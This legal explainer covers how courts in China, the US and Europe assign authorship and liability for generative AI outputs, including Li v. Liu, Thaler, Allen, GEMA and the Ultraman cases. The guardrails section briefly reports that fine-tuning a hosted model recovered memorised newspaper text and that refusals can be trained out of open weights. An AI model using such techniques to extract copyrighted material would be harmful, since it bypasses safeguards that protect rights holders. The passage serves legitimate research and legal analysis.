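# Court rulings on who is accountable for the outputs of generative AI models

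## How courts assign responsibility for what a model produces

Generative AI models are programs that produce text, images, audio or video (the output) in response to a request (the prompt), usually a typed sentence. Since 2023, courts in China, the United States and Europe have had to decide who, if anyone, is the author of an output, who is liable when it copies a protected work, and what care a company owes when an output is false or harms someone. Judges have mostly applied law older than the technology, such as copyright, defamation, negligence and the rules for internet services.

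There is little case law yet. By mid-2026 no American court had reached a final decision on copyright liability for generative AI, even at first instance, according to *AI and copyright*, a survey of British, EU and American cases by the law firm Clifford Chance. Most of the copyright suits concern training, and outputs are often used as evidence of what happened during it.

### One lyric, four possible defendants

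Suppose someone asks a chatbot for the words to a hit song that is still in copyright, and it returns almost the complete lyric without the songwriter's permission. Four parties contributed to this output.

The developer trained the model, probably on web pages that included the lyric. The provider offers the model to the public as a service. One company often does both, but many firms build chatbots on somebody else's model. The user entered the prompt. There may also be a host, which runs a site where people share models for download, including small add-ons that hobbyists have trained on, say, one songwriter's catalogue.

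Copyright liability depends partly on where the model runs, because it attaches to whoever carries out the restricted act, such as making a copy. Clifford Chance considers the analysis often straightforward when a user has downloaded the weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine how a model responds) and runs the model on a laptop. With a hosted service, the provider's servers generate the output, such as a song lyric, perhaps in another country, so it is harder to determine who is responsible and which law applies.

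Direct liability means the court treats the unlawful act as the defendant's own. The songwriter would argue that the provider's servers made the copy and sent it out, and that the developer had already copied the lyric to train the model. The provider would reply that it only runs a machine, and that the user who enters the prompt makes the copy. In May 2026 a Munich court decided a case about false statements in an AI Overview, the machine-written summary Google shows with search results. The court classified Google as a direct infringer because the summary was Google's own content, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026).

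Contributory liability is liability for helping or inducing someone else's unlawful act. The songwriter must therefore show first that the user infringed, and then that the provider is sufficiently tied to the infringement. The second part became difficult to prove in the United States in March 2026, when the Supreme Court decided Cox v. Sony, a case about internet access. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), the defendant must have intended the infringement, and a plaintiff can prove that intent only by showing that the defendant induced infringement or provided a service tailored to it. A general chatbot that sometimes prints a lyric fits neither description well, but a downloadable add-on advertised as "every word she ever wrote" would fit much better.

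English law has a related concept of "authorising" another person's infringement, which no court had applied to an AI provider when Clifford Chance wrote. In older cases, makers of double tape decks typically escaped liability, while operators of file-sharing sites with search functions and guides to pirated content did not. Clifford Chance expects the outcome for AI providers to depend on how much control the provider keeps and whether it took steps against infringement. A hosted chatbot looks more like the file-sharing site than the tape deck in terms of control, since the provider can inspect every prompt and block any answer.

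If a provider has a good lyric filter but its model still reproduces one song's lyrics, the filter is no defence under strict liability, which applies to a defendant who caused the harm, regardless of the care taken. It may be a complete defence under fault liability, which requires intent or a lack of reasonable care. German copyright law uses both standards, allowing an injunction without fault but damages only for intent or negligence. A careful provider could therefore have to stop reproducing the lyrics but owe no damages for having reproduced them.

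Whether a provider is at fault depends on its duty of care, the legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harming others. This means asking whether a reasonable provider would have filtered the best-known songs, and whether it would have acted when the music publisher first wrote in. In November 2026, Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General (a legal adviser) at the EU's highest court, proposed a test with a similar element for chatbots that reuse press articles. He would hold the provider responsible if the reuse is inherent in its business model, or if the provider lacks adequate measures to counter the reuse credibly and effectively, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026).

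Finally, the hosting exemption shields a service from liability for content its users supply, usually until someone notifies it. The chatbot provider has difficulty relying on this exemption because the user supplied a question and a title, while the model generated the lyric. The model-sharing site has a stronger case because a user uploaded the add-on. It can plead the exemption until the songwriter complains, and must then act. If the site also lets visitors run the add-on in their browser, it becomes a provider too, which weakens its position.

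### How a model comes to copy

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token that might come next, and the software picks one. Training sets the weights that produce those probabilities. The training program runs real text through the model, compares the model's predictions with the actual next token, and adjusts the weights to make that token more likely.

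Training on billions of passages mostly gives a model general regularities of grammar, style and rhyme. But when a chorus appears on hundreds of lyric sites, training repeats the same adjustment to the model's weights until the model predicts each next word with near certainty. The model has then memorised the chorus, meaning that its weights retain enough of the text for it to reproduce the chorus recognisably. Repetition is a likely cause, though researchers do not fully understand why models memorise some texts and not others.

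How much sticks is measurable. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 200 books on 14 models whose weights anyone can download. They took a window of 100 tokens, gave the model the first 50, and computed the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. Then they moved the window ten characters along and did it again, to the end of the book. The probability of a whole continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

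$$p = \prod_{t=1}^{50} \Pr(\text{token}_t \mid \text{everything before it})$$

Multiplying token probabilities quickly produces a small number. If each of 50 tokens has a 90% chance of being correct, all 50 come out right only about once in 200 attempts. The researchers counted a passage as extracted when *p* was at least 0.1%, or one in a thousand attempts.

Most models had memorised little of most books. The main exception was Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. It could reproduce passages covering about 91% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* with a probability of at least 1%, and passages covering 43% with a probability of at least 50%. Given the first few words of the first chapter, it reproduced nearly the whole book. The same model had memorised less than 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, who was suing Meta at the time. Across random passages from the collection that contained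 both books, the extraction rate was about 0.6%.

To check whether the long matches could be chance, Cooper and colleagues ran the procedure on books published after Llama's training ended. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage came close to the threshold. The measurement is therefore sound, and it creates problems for both sides in court. A developer can cite the 0.6% average, but that does not answer a claim by the owner of *Harry Potter*. An author who sues on behalf of all authors has to explain why the weights contain one book but not another.

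The experiment is only partly comparable to the case of the chatbot and the lyric, however. The team tested models that simply continue a text, without the later training that turns a model into a chatbot, and mostly prompted them with 50 tokens of the book. Such a prompt is a steering prompt because it pushes the model towards a particular result. "What are the words to this song?" is an open-ended prompt because it leaves the content of the answer to the model. The difference affects who is responsible for the copy, since a user who pastes in the first verse and demands the rest has contributed more to the copy than one who only asks for the words.

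Evidence of copying also has to meet a minimum length. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, gives the accepted minimum as 50 tokens, or roughly 37 words, and distinguishes memorisation in a model's weights from extraction in its outputs. A chatbot repeating a sentence on request does not prove that it was trained on that sentence. Cooper objects to the headline figure in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a 2026 paper reporting that specially retrained models could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. Prospective plaintiffs had been asking about the figure as possible evidence, but it counted five-word matches pooled over 100 attempts per excerpt, with prompts that summarised the excerpt in detail. Cooper does not dispute that models memorise a great deal, or that the paper also found some matches hundreds of words long.

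Courts have split on whether memorising a work makes a model's weights a copy of it. In GEMA v. OpenAI, the Munich court found that song lyrics were stored in the model, while in Getty Images v. Stability AI, the English High Court found, on the evidence before it, that the model stored no works. If the weights are a copy, the developer and anyone who distributes them may be liable before any user enters a prompt.

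### How a model comes to state a falsehood

Suppose the user next asks whether the songwriter ever lost a plagiarism case. Even if the training text contains nothing about this, the model still computes probabilities. Sentences about musicians and plagiarism typically include a year, a court and a sum of money, so the model can fluently produce all three for a lawsuit that never took place.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces such errors to two stages of a model's development. When a model learns from raw text, errors follow statistically wherever nothing in the data separates a true statement from a false one that looks just like it. Developers then test and tune the model in ways that can reward guessing. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with a 20% chance of being right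 scores 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" always scores zero. Models tuned to such tests learn to guess. This matters to a court applying fault liability because the developer did not intend any particular falsehood but can hardly call falsehoods in general unforeseeable.

With retrieval, the service fetches web pages or documents when it receives a query, and the model writes its answer from them. This can fill gaps in the training data, but the model may misread or mix up what was fetched. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks* (Vetrugno, 2026) recounts the Munich case, in which Google's overview wrongly described a publishing house as running subscription scams. Retrieval also allows a model to reproduce text it hasn't memorised. If a chatbot has just fetched a lyric from a fan site, its output doesn't show whether the lyric is stored in the model's weights.

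### What a developer or provider can change

Whether the company took enough care depends on what it could have done. These are the main controls it could have used, applied to the lyric and the invented lawsuit.

| Control | Effect | Who can apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of training data | Leaves the lyric out, or brings it in under licence | Developer |
| Deduplication | Removes repeated copies, so that fewer passages stick | Developer |
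| Refusal training | Makes the model likelier to decline or summarise when a user asks for lyrics | Developer, or a provider that can retrain the model |
| Prompt filter | Stops the request before it reaches the model | Provider |
| Output filter | Compares the answer with protected texts and blocks a match | Provider |
| Retrieval checks | Limit which pages the service fetches, and test the answer against them | Provider |
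| Warnings | Alert the user that the answer may be wrong | Provider |
| Complaint handling | Lets the songwriter report an output and have it blocked | Provider or host |

Guardrails are technical measures, such as refusal training and filters, that stop a model from producing certain outputs. They do not remove memorised text from the weights. Cooper reports that co-author Javi Rando retrained ChatGPT through OpenAI's public interface and recovered pieces of *New York Times* articles. Filters are part of the service around the model, so they no longer apply when a developer publishes the weights. Anyone who downloads the weights can also train the refusals away.

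An output filter that blocks known lyrics cannot catch an invented lawsuit, because a new falsehood is not on any list. The remaining safeguards are retrieval checks, warnings and complaints, and warnings may carry little weight in court. A Munich court rejected Google's argument that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly, the German broadcaster DW reported. The court treated the AI overview as a self-contained statement.

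### How much each kind of ruling counts

Headlines tend to obscure the differences between rulings, and several of the best-known AI rulings are preliminary. An American defendant can begin with a motion to dismiss, which argues that the claim would fail even if every fact alleged were true. The judge assumes the properly pleaded facts are true only to decide that motion, as a Lewis & Clark Law School course outline on civil procedure explains. If a songwriter alleges that a chatbot printed a lyric ten thousand times, the judge decides the motion as if it had. Denying the motion only allows the songwriter to try to prove the allegation.

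Summary judgment usually comes later, once the parties have gathered evidence. The court decides without a trial because no genuine dispute remains over any material fact, according to *An International Guide to Patent Case Management for Judges* from WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency. Such a ruling carries more weight, but it depends on the evidence the parties presented. In Kadrey v. Meta, the judge found for Meta but complained that the authors suing it had offered no evidence for the one argument he thought might win. Federal district judges must follow Supreme Court rulings such as Cox. However, a district judge's decision does not bind other district judges, or even the same judge in another case, according to a 2011 Supreme Court footnote reproduced by the legal research service Alexi.

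A German interim injunction is a temporary order that a court can issue quickly, before it decides the full case. The claimant only has to show that its facts are more likely than not, and may rely on its own sworn statement. Some judges still grant one in urgent cases without hearing the defendant, according to the law firm Willkie's guide *Introduction to German Civil Procedure 5* (2023). If the claim later fails in regular proceedings, the claimant must pay for the damage that enforcement caused. Judges should still assess the law in full, so the legal reasoning in the Munich order against Google deserves more attention than its findings of fact.

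Advocates General advise the Court of Justice but take no part in its decisions, as a 2019 European Parliament briefing explains. The Court tends to follow their opinions, according to Belga's news report *EU court advisor rejects Google appeal in Android antitrust case*. Szpunar's opinion of 3 November 2026 is therefore a good forecast of the coming judgment. Unlike the opinion, the judgment will bind the Hungarian court that referred the case and other national courts facing a similar problem.

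Chinese judgments generally do not bind other courts. The exception, in practice, is a small set of guiding cases issued by the Supreme People's Court, which judges must "refer to" in similar disputes, according to the Library of Congress (2020). Reference cases in a national database that opened in early 2024 rank next in authority, according to the blog Supreme People's Court Monitor. Chinese lawyers study ordinary judgments and argue from them, so a ruling by one internet court can influence another, though the second court may still reach a different result on the same kind of output.

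## Who is the author: Li v. Liu and Thaler v. Perlmutter

The Beijing Internet Court's *Li v. Liu* (2023) was the first Chinese decision on who is the author of an AI-generated image, according to Lin (2025), in *Protecting AI-Generated Images as Works of Fine Art in China*. The winner received only 500 yuan, about $70. In China and the United States, copyright normally belongs first to the author, who can stop others from copying the work. An output without an author has no copyright, so its user cannot sue anyone for copying it.

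In Thaler v. Perlmutter, the best-known American case, Stephen Thaler told the US Copyright Office that his machine had made a picture by itself, whereas Li had told the court that the model was a tool.

### How Li made the picture

Li generated the picture on 24 February 2023 with Stable Diffusion, an image model whose weights anyone can download. The software came in a package that a user of the video site Bilibili had shared. Li added a model tuned for realistic Asian faces and a small add-on for women in traditional Chinese dress, both made by other people.

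The prompt specified an ultra-realistic colour photograph of a "Japan idol" outdoors in the hour before sunset, with black eyes and reddish-brown plaits, as well as a film stock and a lens. A second, negative prompt listed what the picture should not contain, such as cartoons and missing fingers. Li had copied nearly all of the negative prompt from an online forum, and wrote only the short part that excluded paintings, cartoons and computer renderings.

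Stable Diffusion starts from random noise and turns it into a picture step by step, guided by the prompt. Li set the number of steps to 33 and the guidance scale, which controls how closely the software follows the prompt, to 9. The seed, a number that fixes the starting noise, was 2692150200. The same inputs should produce the same picture, so Li could film the whole process for the court.

Li then changed the add-on's influence, next lowered the seed by one, and finally added words to the prompt, including "shy" and "cool pose", generating a new picture after each change. The fourth picture was the one in dispute.

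Li posted the picture on the social network Xiaohongshu, tagged as an AI illustration. Four days later Liu used it to illustrate a poem on another platform, without the watermark that carried Li's user number. Liu told the court that the picture had come from a web search, and submitted advertisements to show how little such pictures cost. One seller offered more than 12,000 of them for 9.9 yuan.

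### Why the court chose the user

Chinese law protects original intellectual achievements in literature, art and science. The court found the intellectual achievement in everything Li did between imagining the picture and choosing the final version. Originality was harder to establish because it requires the author's personal expression, which excludes mechanical results that come out the same whoever produces them. The court conceded that the model had "drawn" most of the lines and colours, but found that Li had designed the figure through the prompts, arranged the composition through the settings, and kept adjusting both. It added that the more specific and distinctive a user's description is, the more the picture reflects that user's personal expression.

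Li also changed individual prompts and settings under the court's inspection and got different pictures. The court concluded that different people could use the model to make different things. This is weaker evidence than the court suggests, because it shows that the inputs affect the picture but not that Li knew how. Lowering the seed by one also changes the picture, and no user can predict how. Ran, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *China GenAI Litigation Update*, report a similar criticism from Chinese scholars, that the courts overlook how much of the result the user cannot control. The sequence of attempts is better evidence of authorship, since Li looked at each picture before deciding what to change.

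The court ruled out the model as the author because Chinese law recognises only people and organisations as authors. It also ruled out the developer, which had put its intellectual effort into the model and not into this picture. The developer had neither intended the picture nor determined its content in advance, so the court called it the producer of a creation tool. The licence for Stable Diffusion supported this conclusion because it disclaimed any rights in the outputs.

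The court also had to distinguish Li from a client who commissions a painting and describes what it should show. In that case the painter is generally the author, and Li looks rather like the client. The court answered that a painter has a will and makes choices, while current models have no free will and are not legal persons. That left Li as the only possible author, but it does not show that Li contributed enough to be one, because a client who replaces the painter with a machine contributes no more to the painting than before.

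The court found that Liu had infringed two rights by putting the picture online without permission and removing the watermark that identified its author. Li had asked for 5,000 yuan. The court could not calculate Li's loss or Liu's gain, and did not accept that the pictures in the advertisements were comparable. It awarded 500 yuan, the lowest sum the statute allows, and ordered Liu to post a public apology for at least 24 hours. It also said that people in Li's position should clearly label their pictures as AI-generated, which Li had done.

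Neither side appealed, and the judgment took effect, according to the Beijing Internet Court's summary, translated in the National Law Review's *Early Jurisprudence from Beijing on the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The summary bases ownership on each participant's original contribution and counts the developer as a participant, so the ruling does not exclude developers in every case. A company whose greeting-card software fixed the layout and characters, and let users change only the name, would have a much better claim than the maker of Stable Diffusion.

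A court in Changshu later followed the same approach in Lin Chen v. Hangzhou Gaosi, a dispute over an image made with the commercial generator Midjourney. Ran and colleagues report that the court found the plaintiff had made personal choices by refining the prompts and generating successive versions, and ruled in the plaintiff's favor. But the Supreme People's Court left open whether AI-generated content can have copyright when it issued national guidance on AI disputes in September 2026, according to MLex's *China top court issues first AI dispute guidelines, leaves copyright questions open* (2026).

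### Thaler and the machine named as author

Thaler, a computer scientist, built a system he called the Creativity Machine and applied to register the copyright in one of its pictures, "A Recent Entrance to Paradise". He listed the machine as the author and himself as the owner, and described the picture as "Created autonomously by machine". The Copyright Office refused the application because no human had created the picture.

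Thaler twice asked the Copyright Office to reconsider. Both times he agreed that the picture lacked traditional human authorship, but argued that the law should not require it. He also relied on the rule on works made for hire, under which an employer counts as the author of what its employees create. The Office replied that he had no contract with the machine.

In 2023 a federal District Court in Washington upheld the refusal and called human authorship a "bedrock requirement of copyright". By then Thaler was also arguing that he had instructed and directed the machine. The judge held that he had raised this argument too late, since the Office had decided the application on the facts he gave it.

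On appeal, the D.C. Circuit agreed in March 2025. Its opinion in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* rests on the wording of the Copyright Act of 1976. The Act never defines "author", so the court looked at what its other provisions imply about authors. Copyright usually lasts for the author's life plus 70 years. Certain rights pass to a widow, widower or children, and a transfer needs the owner's signature. Joint authors must intend to combine their work. Where the Act mentions machines, it treats them as things people own and use.

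The court acknowledged that none of these provisions is decisive alone. For example, married women in the nineteenth century could be authors even when the law barred them from owning their copyrights. But the court reasoned that the Act as a whole makes sense only if authors are human. It also inferred that Congress adopted this meaning in 1976, because the Copyright Office had formally required a human author since 1973.

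Thaler's employment argument failed for a related reason. The Act says that an employer is "considered the author", and the court read this as transferring rights in something a human made first. Thaler also warned that the rule would discourage creative work. The court replied that machines do not respond to economic incentives and that people can still seek copyright in works they make with AI.

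Most important for ordinary users, the court said that the human-authorship rule does not exclude works made with the help of AI. It noted the disagreement over how much help is too much but declined to resolve it, because Thaler had listed only the machine as the author. If he had filled in the form differently, the case might have been about prompting. The court also left open whether the Constitution itself requires a human author, and whether Thaler could have qualified as the author by building and using the machine.

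On 2 March 2026, the Supreme Court refused without comment to hear Thaler's appeal (Bomboy, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, 2026). The refusal leaves the appeals court's ruling in place but does not endorse it. The Court can still take up human authorship in a later case (Morgan Lewis, *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted*, 2026).

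### Whether prompting is enough: Allen v. Perlmutter

Jason Allen's case, in the federal District Court in Colorado, raises a question that Thaler's did not, which is whether a person who prompts an AI model can be the author of the picture it generates. Mondaq's *When 600 Prompts Still Aren’t Enough* reports that Allen used about 600 prompts in 2022 to obtain a picture from Midjourney. He edited it in Photoshop, enlarged it with other software, and applied to register the copyright under his own name.

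The Copyright Office was willing to register the parts Allen had made himself if he disclaimed the underlying Midjourney image. He declined, and the Office refused the application in December 2022. In 2023 it rejected two requests to reconsider. Allen sued in September 2024, according to a chronology by the law firm McBrayer.

The U.S. Copyright Office explains its reasons in *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a brief filed in January. Copyright protects the particular expression of an idea, not the idea itself. The Office argues that Allen's prompts supplied ideas, while Midjourney produced the expression, the actual shapes and colours. It says that neither the effort he put into the prompts nor his choice of a favourite result made a difference. This is one party's account. The Office does not oppose AI-assisted work in general, and it says it has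 registered thousands of works created using AI.

The Beijing court recognized Li as an author after he generated four pictures with a mostly borrowed negative prompt. Allen did far more work, but the Copyright Office refused him registration because it applied a different test. The Beijing court credited Li for choosing and adjusting, so Allen would have had a good chance in China. The Office asks who controlled the expression, and would probably have rejected Li's picture because the Beijing court itself found that the model drew most of it.

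Both tests have drawbacks. The Chinese test can give someone exclusive rights over details that chance supplied. The American test can deny protection to a user who rejected hundreds of pictures before finding the right one, though a photographer who keeps one frame out of hundreds has no such difficulty. But the photographer chooses where to stand and when to press the shutter, and the camera records what is there, whereas a prompt leaves much more of the picture undetermined.

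Allen's case was still pending on 28 May 2026, according to Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office’s Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026), and no ruling appears to have been reported since. A ruling may not settle much, because the judge is reviewing the Copyright Office's decision using the material the Office had at the time. Judges interpret the statute for themselves, but the Office argues that they should defer to how it applied the law to Allen's picture. If the judge agrees, the Office could win because its conclusion about that one picture was reasonable, without the judge ruling that prompts can never be enough.

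English law takes a third approach, treating as the author of a computer-generated work whoever made the "necessary arrangements" for creating it. That provision is older than generative AI, and in 2026 the government proposed removing it. It seems to require less creativity from the user than either the Beijing court or the Copyright Office does. But it is not obvious who makes the arrangements for a chatbot's poem, because the user typed a sentence and the provider arranged nearly everything else.

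### Why the author is not always the one who is liable

If the user is the author, it may seem fair that the user also answer for the output. In the licence that Li submitted as evidence, the licensor claims no rights in what the model generates, and the next sentence reads: "You are accountable for the Output you generate and its subsequent uses." A provision of Chinese copyright law also links authorship to responsibility. An organisation counts as the author of a work if it directed the work, the work represents its will, and it bears responsibility for the work.

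However, that provision uses responsibility to help identify an author and does not limit infringement to authors. The licence is an agreement between the user and the licensor, so it cannot take away the claim of a songwriter who never signed it. The Beijing court relied on the licence only to confirm that the developer did not want the copyright. Nobody had accused Li of infringement, so the court did not need to apply the sentence about accountability.

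Li v. Liu shows that authorship and liability are separate questions. Liu made no creative choices in the picture but was liable for posting it. Courts treat the person who made the creative choices as the author, but they hold liable whoever caused the harm or could have prevented it.

Liability for infringement does not follow authorship. When a chatbot returns a hit song's lyric, the songwriter is the only author involved, because neither the user who asked for the words nor the provider wrote them. If liability followed authorship, the songwriter would be liable for infringing their own copyright.

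An output with no author can infringe just as easily. Suppose Thaler's machine had, without any instruction, reproduced a well-known photograph. Thaler could not have registered the result, but the photographer could still have objected when he published it. Similarly, a company that uses a purely machine-made picture in its advertising may be unable to stop competitors from copying it, but could still face a claim that the picture copies someone else's.

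A user can also be the author of an image that exposes the provider to a copyright claim. For example, a user might spend an evening refining a street scene, and the model might fill one wall with a mural it has memorised. In China, the user might well own the copyright in the scene, apart from the mural, but the muralist could still sue the provider whose servers made the copy. The user may never have seen the mural, whereas the developer could have removed duplicate images of it before training, and the provider could have filtered the output. Making the author alone liable would put the whole burden on the person least able to prevent the copying and give the companies little reason to prevent it.

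AI providers can face copyright liability for outputs even when someone else wrote the prompt. In November 2025, a New York judge refused to dismiss publishers' claim that the AI company Cohere directly infringes their copyright through its models' outputs, according to Bloomberg Law's *Condé Nast Copyright Lawsuit Over Cohere’s AI Training Advances* (2025). The Copyright Alliance's *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2025* (2025) reports that a Munich court held OpenAI liable in GEMA's case the same month. The court refused to shift responsibility to the user.

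The language of some rulings can hide the difference between authorship and liability. When another Munich court called an AI Overview Google's "own content", it was deciding who is liable for a false statement, not whether Google holds copyright in the summary. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) also separates the two subjects. It covers whether outputs can have copyright and leaves the allocation of liability to a later part.

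The same evidence can still bear on both questions. A log of detailed prompts would help a user prove authorship, but if the output turned out to be a copy, the log would also help the provider argue that the user had steered the model towards it. Conversely, a songwriter suing a provider might quote the Copyright Office's view that prompts do not control expression. Neither argument would be conclusive. In one of China's two cases about the character Ultraman, the court accepted that users' commands determined what the model generated, but still held the provider liable for failing to take reasonable care.

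## The two Ultraman cases in China

Ultraman is a superhero from a Japanese science fiction franchise that is famous in China. Tsuburaya Productions owns the copyright, and in early 2024 its exclusive Chinese licensee sued two AI companies over pictures of the character, asking each for 300,000 yuan (about $42,000). The licensee won both cases. The Guangzhou court found that the AI company itself had infringed the copyright, while the Hangzhou court treated the users as the infringers and held the AI company in that case liable for not stopping them.

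### A website that drew Ultraman on request

The Guangzhou Internet Court (2024) ruled first, on 8 February, in what may be the first decision anywhere to hold the operator of a generative AI service directly liable for copyright infringement. The defendant ran a website, which the judgment calls "Tab", with a chatbot and an image generator. As Bird & Bird's *Liability of AI Service Providers for Copyright Infringement* (2024) explains, another company had built the image model. The site sent each prompt to that model through a programming interface and showed the user the result, so the defendant was a provider but not a developer.

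In December 2023 the licensee tried the site. The prompt "Generate Ultraman" produced a picture of the hero, and requests for Ultraman with long hair or in an illustration style produced variations. *生成AI による著作権侵害の一考察* (呉, 2025), a Japanese article on the case, reports that none of the prompts described the costume. The model supplied the crystal on the chest and the striped, V-shaped breastplate.

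The court compared ten of the pictures with Ultraman Tiga, one version of the character. Three were so close that they infringed the right of reproduction. The other seven kept some of Tiga's distinctive features but added new ones, such as an illustrated style or parts of another cartoon character, so they infringed the right of adaptation. The licensee also relied on the right of information network dissemination, which covers making a work available online for people to access when and where they choose. The court declined to rule on that right because it had already found that the same acts infringed the other two.

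Infringement in China requires both similarity and access, meaning that the defendant had an opportunity to see the original. The court presumed access because Ultraman is famous and the series is on streaming sites such as iQiyi. This presumption suits a human illustrator better than a company that had not trained a model, and 呉 notes that the court left unclear whether the website's access counts or the model supplier's. The generated pictures are better evidence of access, because a model that adds the right stripes when given only a name has almost certainly trained on pictures of Ultraman.

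The court ordered the company to take technical measures, such as keyword filtering, to stop generating pictures substantially similar to Ultraman. The company had already blocked some keywords, but other Ultraman-related words still produced the character during the trial. KWM's *China's First Case on AIGC Output Infringement* reports that the order therefore extends to any Ultraman-related prompt. A keyword filter alone is unlikely to achieve this, since a user can describe the hero without naming him. The company would probably also need to check the generated pictures.

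The licensee had also asked for Ultraman pictures to be removed from the training data. The court refused because the company had not trained the model. The licensee had not sued the model's supplier, so the order left the model unchanged, and other websites using it could still generate images of Ultraman.

### The 2023 Interim Measures and the duty of care

The company argued mainly that the image function belonged to its supplier. The court rejected this defence, relying on the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and other regulators issued in July 2023 and which took effect on 15 August 2023. The measures require providers to use training data and base models from lawful sources and not to infringe intellectual property, according to the magazine 新民周刊 (2025). A provider that discovers unlawful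 output must stop generating it, remove it, and retrain or otherwise improve the model.

Article 22 defines a provider as anyone who uses generative AI technology to provide a generative AI service, including by offering a programming interface. The court read this as covering a website that connects to someone else's interface. Tab meets the main definition because it used generative AI to serve the public, although the words about interfaces fit its supplier better.

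The court then turned to damages, for which it required fault. It found that the company had neglected three duties of care:

- **Complaint channel.** Article 15 requires one, and by the date of the trial the website had none through which a copyright owner could report a picture.
- **Risk warning.** The court derived this duty from Article 4. The terms of use did not tell users to respect other people's rights, and the court thought users might not understand the risk of infringement.
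- **Labelling.** Article 12 requires providers to mark AI-generated content. The court said that labels protect copyright owners as well as the public's right to know.

Only the first omission is obviously connected to the infringement, since a complaint could have led the company to block the character earlier. A warning would not have changed the pictures in evidence, because the person entering the prompts was acting for the licensee. A label might stop a buyer from mistaking a picture for official merchandise, but the picture would still be a copy. Jiang and Wu (2024) see an advantage in this approach. In *The world’s first case involving a generative artificial intelligence*, they say it shifted the burden of proof on causation to the defendant and avoided the evidentiary problems that claimants face in Europe and America. However, a provider could fulfil all three duties and still generate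 the same ten pictures.

*生成式人工智能平台的著作权侵权责任* (熊, 2025), a Chinese law review article, objects that the Interim Measures are administrative rules based on public law, such as the Cybersecurity Law, and cannot directly determine copyright liability. The rules are also inconsistent, since Article 22 refers to companies that provide a service, while Article 9 gives those companies the responsibilities of a content producer. The objection is strong against using the Measures to decide who infringed, but weaker against using them to decide what reasonable care requires, because a precaution that regulators demand of every provider is at least good evidence of what a careful provider would do.

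The licensee could not prove its own loss or the company's profit. The court awarded it 10,000 yuan (about $1,400), including expenses, after considering Ultraman's fame, the limited reach of the pictures, the cost of gathering evidence and the filters the company had added after the claim. Although the licensee won, it had to pay 1,400 of the 2,900 yuan in court fees. The court also warned against overburdening providers while the industry is young. The ruling was legally effective by the end of the month, according to Global Times' *China issues world's 1st legally binding verdict on copyright infringement* (2024).

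### Add-ons that users trained

The licensee sued Hangzhou Shuimu Intelligent Technology on 20 February 2024, twelve days after the Guangzhou ruling, according to a case summary by the law firm CMS. The company's platform let users generate images and train LoRA models. Mondaq's *Landmark Ruling on AI-Generated Content and Copyright Infringement in China* translates the platform's name as "Tentacle AI".

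LoRA stands for low-rank adaptation, a cheap way to teach a large model something new. The model stores its weights in large tables of numbers. LoRA training leaves such a table, *W*, as it is, and instead learns two much smaller tables, *B* and *A*. The software multiplies the small tables together and adds the result to the original:

$$W' = W + s\,BA$$

The user sets *s*, the strength of the addition. If *W* has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it holds a million weights. If *B* has eight columns and *A* has eight rows, the two tables together hold only 16,000 numbers. The add-on is therefore a small file that is easy to share, though it works only with a suitable base model. Li used add-ons of this kind in the Beijing portrait case.

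Users of the Hangzhou platform uploaded pictures of Ultraman, chose a base model, adjusted the settings and trained a LoRA model of the character. They could then publish the LoRA model with a cover picture and samples, and any other user could select it, enter a prompt and get a recognisable Ultraman. The platform displayed Ultraman pictures and LoRA models on its homepage and under the headings "Recommendations" and "IP Works".

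The copyright claim rested on network dissemination, so the Hangzhou Internet Court asked who had made the pictures and add-ons available to the public. It accepted that a platform could be directly liable for doing so itself. But it found that this platform was not directly liable, because users had uploaded the source pictures and decided whether to publish the results, and nothing showed that the platform had acted jointly with them.

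The platform claimed the hosting exemption, arguing that it only combined open-source models into a service and that users supplied the training material. The court agreed that the platform had no general duty to check what users uploaded or generated. It would be liable for contributory infringement only if it was at fault for the specific infringement.

### Why the Hangzhou platform was at fault

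China IP Law Update's *Hangzhou Internet Court*, which summarises the court's announcement, reports that the court regarded generative AI output as normally random and difficult for a platform to identify or control. An Ultraman add-on, however, reliably produces the same character, and other users can reuse it indefinitely, so one upload can lead to any number of infringing pictures. The court concluded that the platform should have foreseen this.

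This reasoning fits the technology well. A provider cannot list every prompt that might make a general model copy something, but the purpose of an Ultraman add-on is clear before anyone enters a prompt. Deleting the add-on is also much easier than filtering everything it might generate. The same reasoning should apply to a site that only offers add-ons for download, since the file works just as reliably on a user's own computer. However, such a site earns nothing from generating pictures and would have a somewhat better case on the court's other factors.

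One of those factors was the type of service. The platform had adapted open-source models for particular uses and dealt directly with the public, so the court expected it to know more about its content than the developer of a base model would. Another was the platform's business model, which included selling memberships and points and rewarding users for publishing models.

Ultraman's fame also counted against the platform. The character was easy to recognise and appeared openly in the cover pictures. This factor favours owners of famous characters. If someone used a little-known illustrator's drawings to train an add-on, a platform could plausibly say that it had noticed nothing until the illustrator complained.

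Finally, the court considered what the platform had done to prevent infringement. The user agreement stated that the platform would not review uploads, and the evidence did not clearly show a prominent complaint channel, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. After the licensee sued, the platform blocked the relevant content and began reviewing material for infringement. The court took this as proof that the platform could have acted earlier, whereas the Guangzhou court had reduced the damages because of similar steps.

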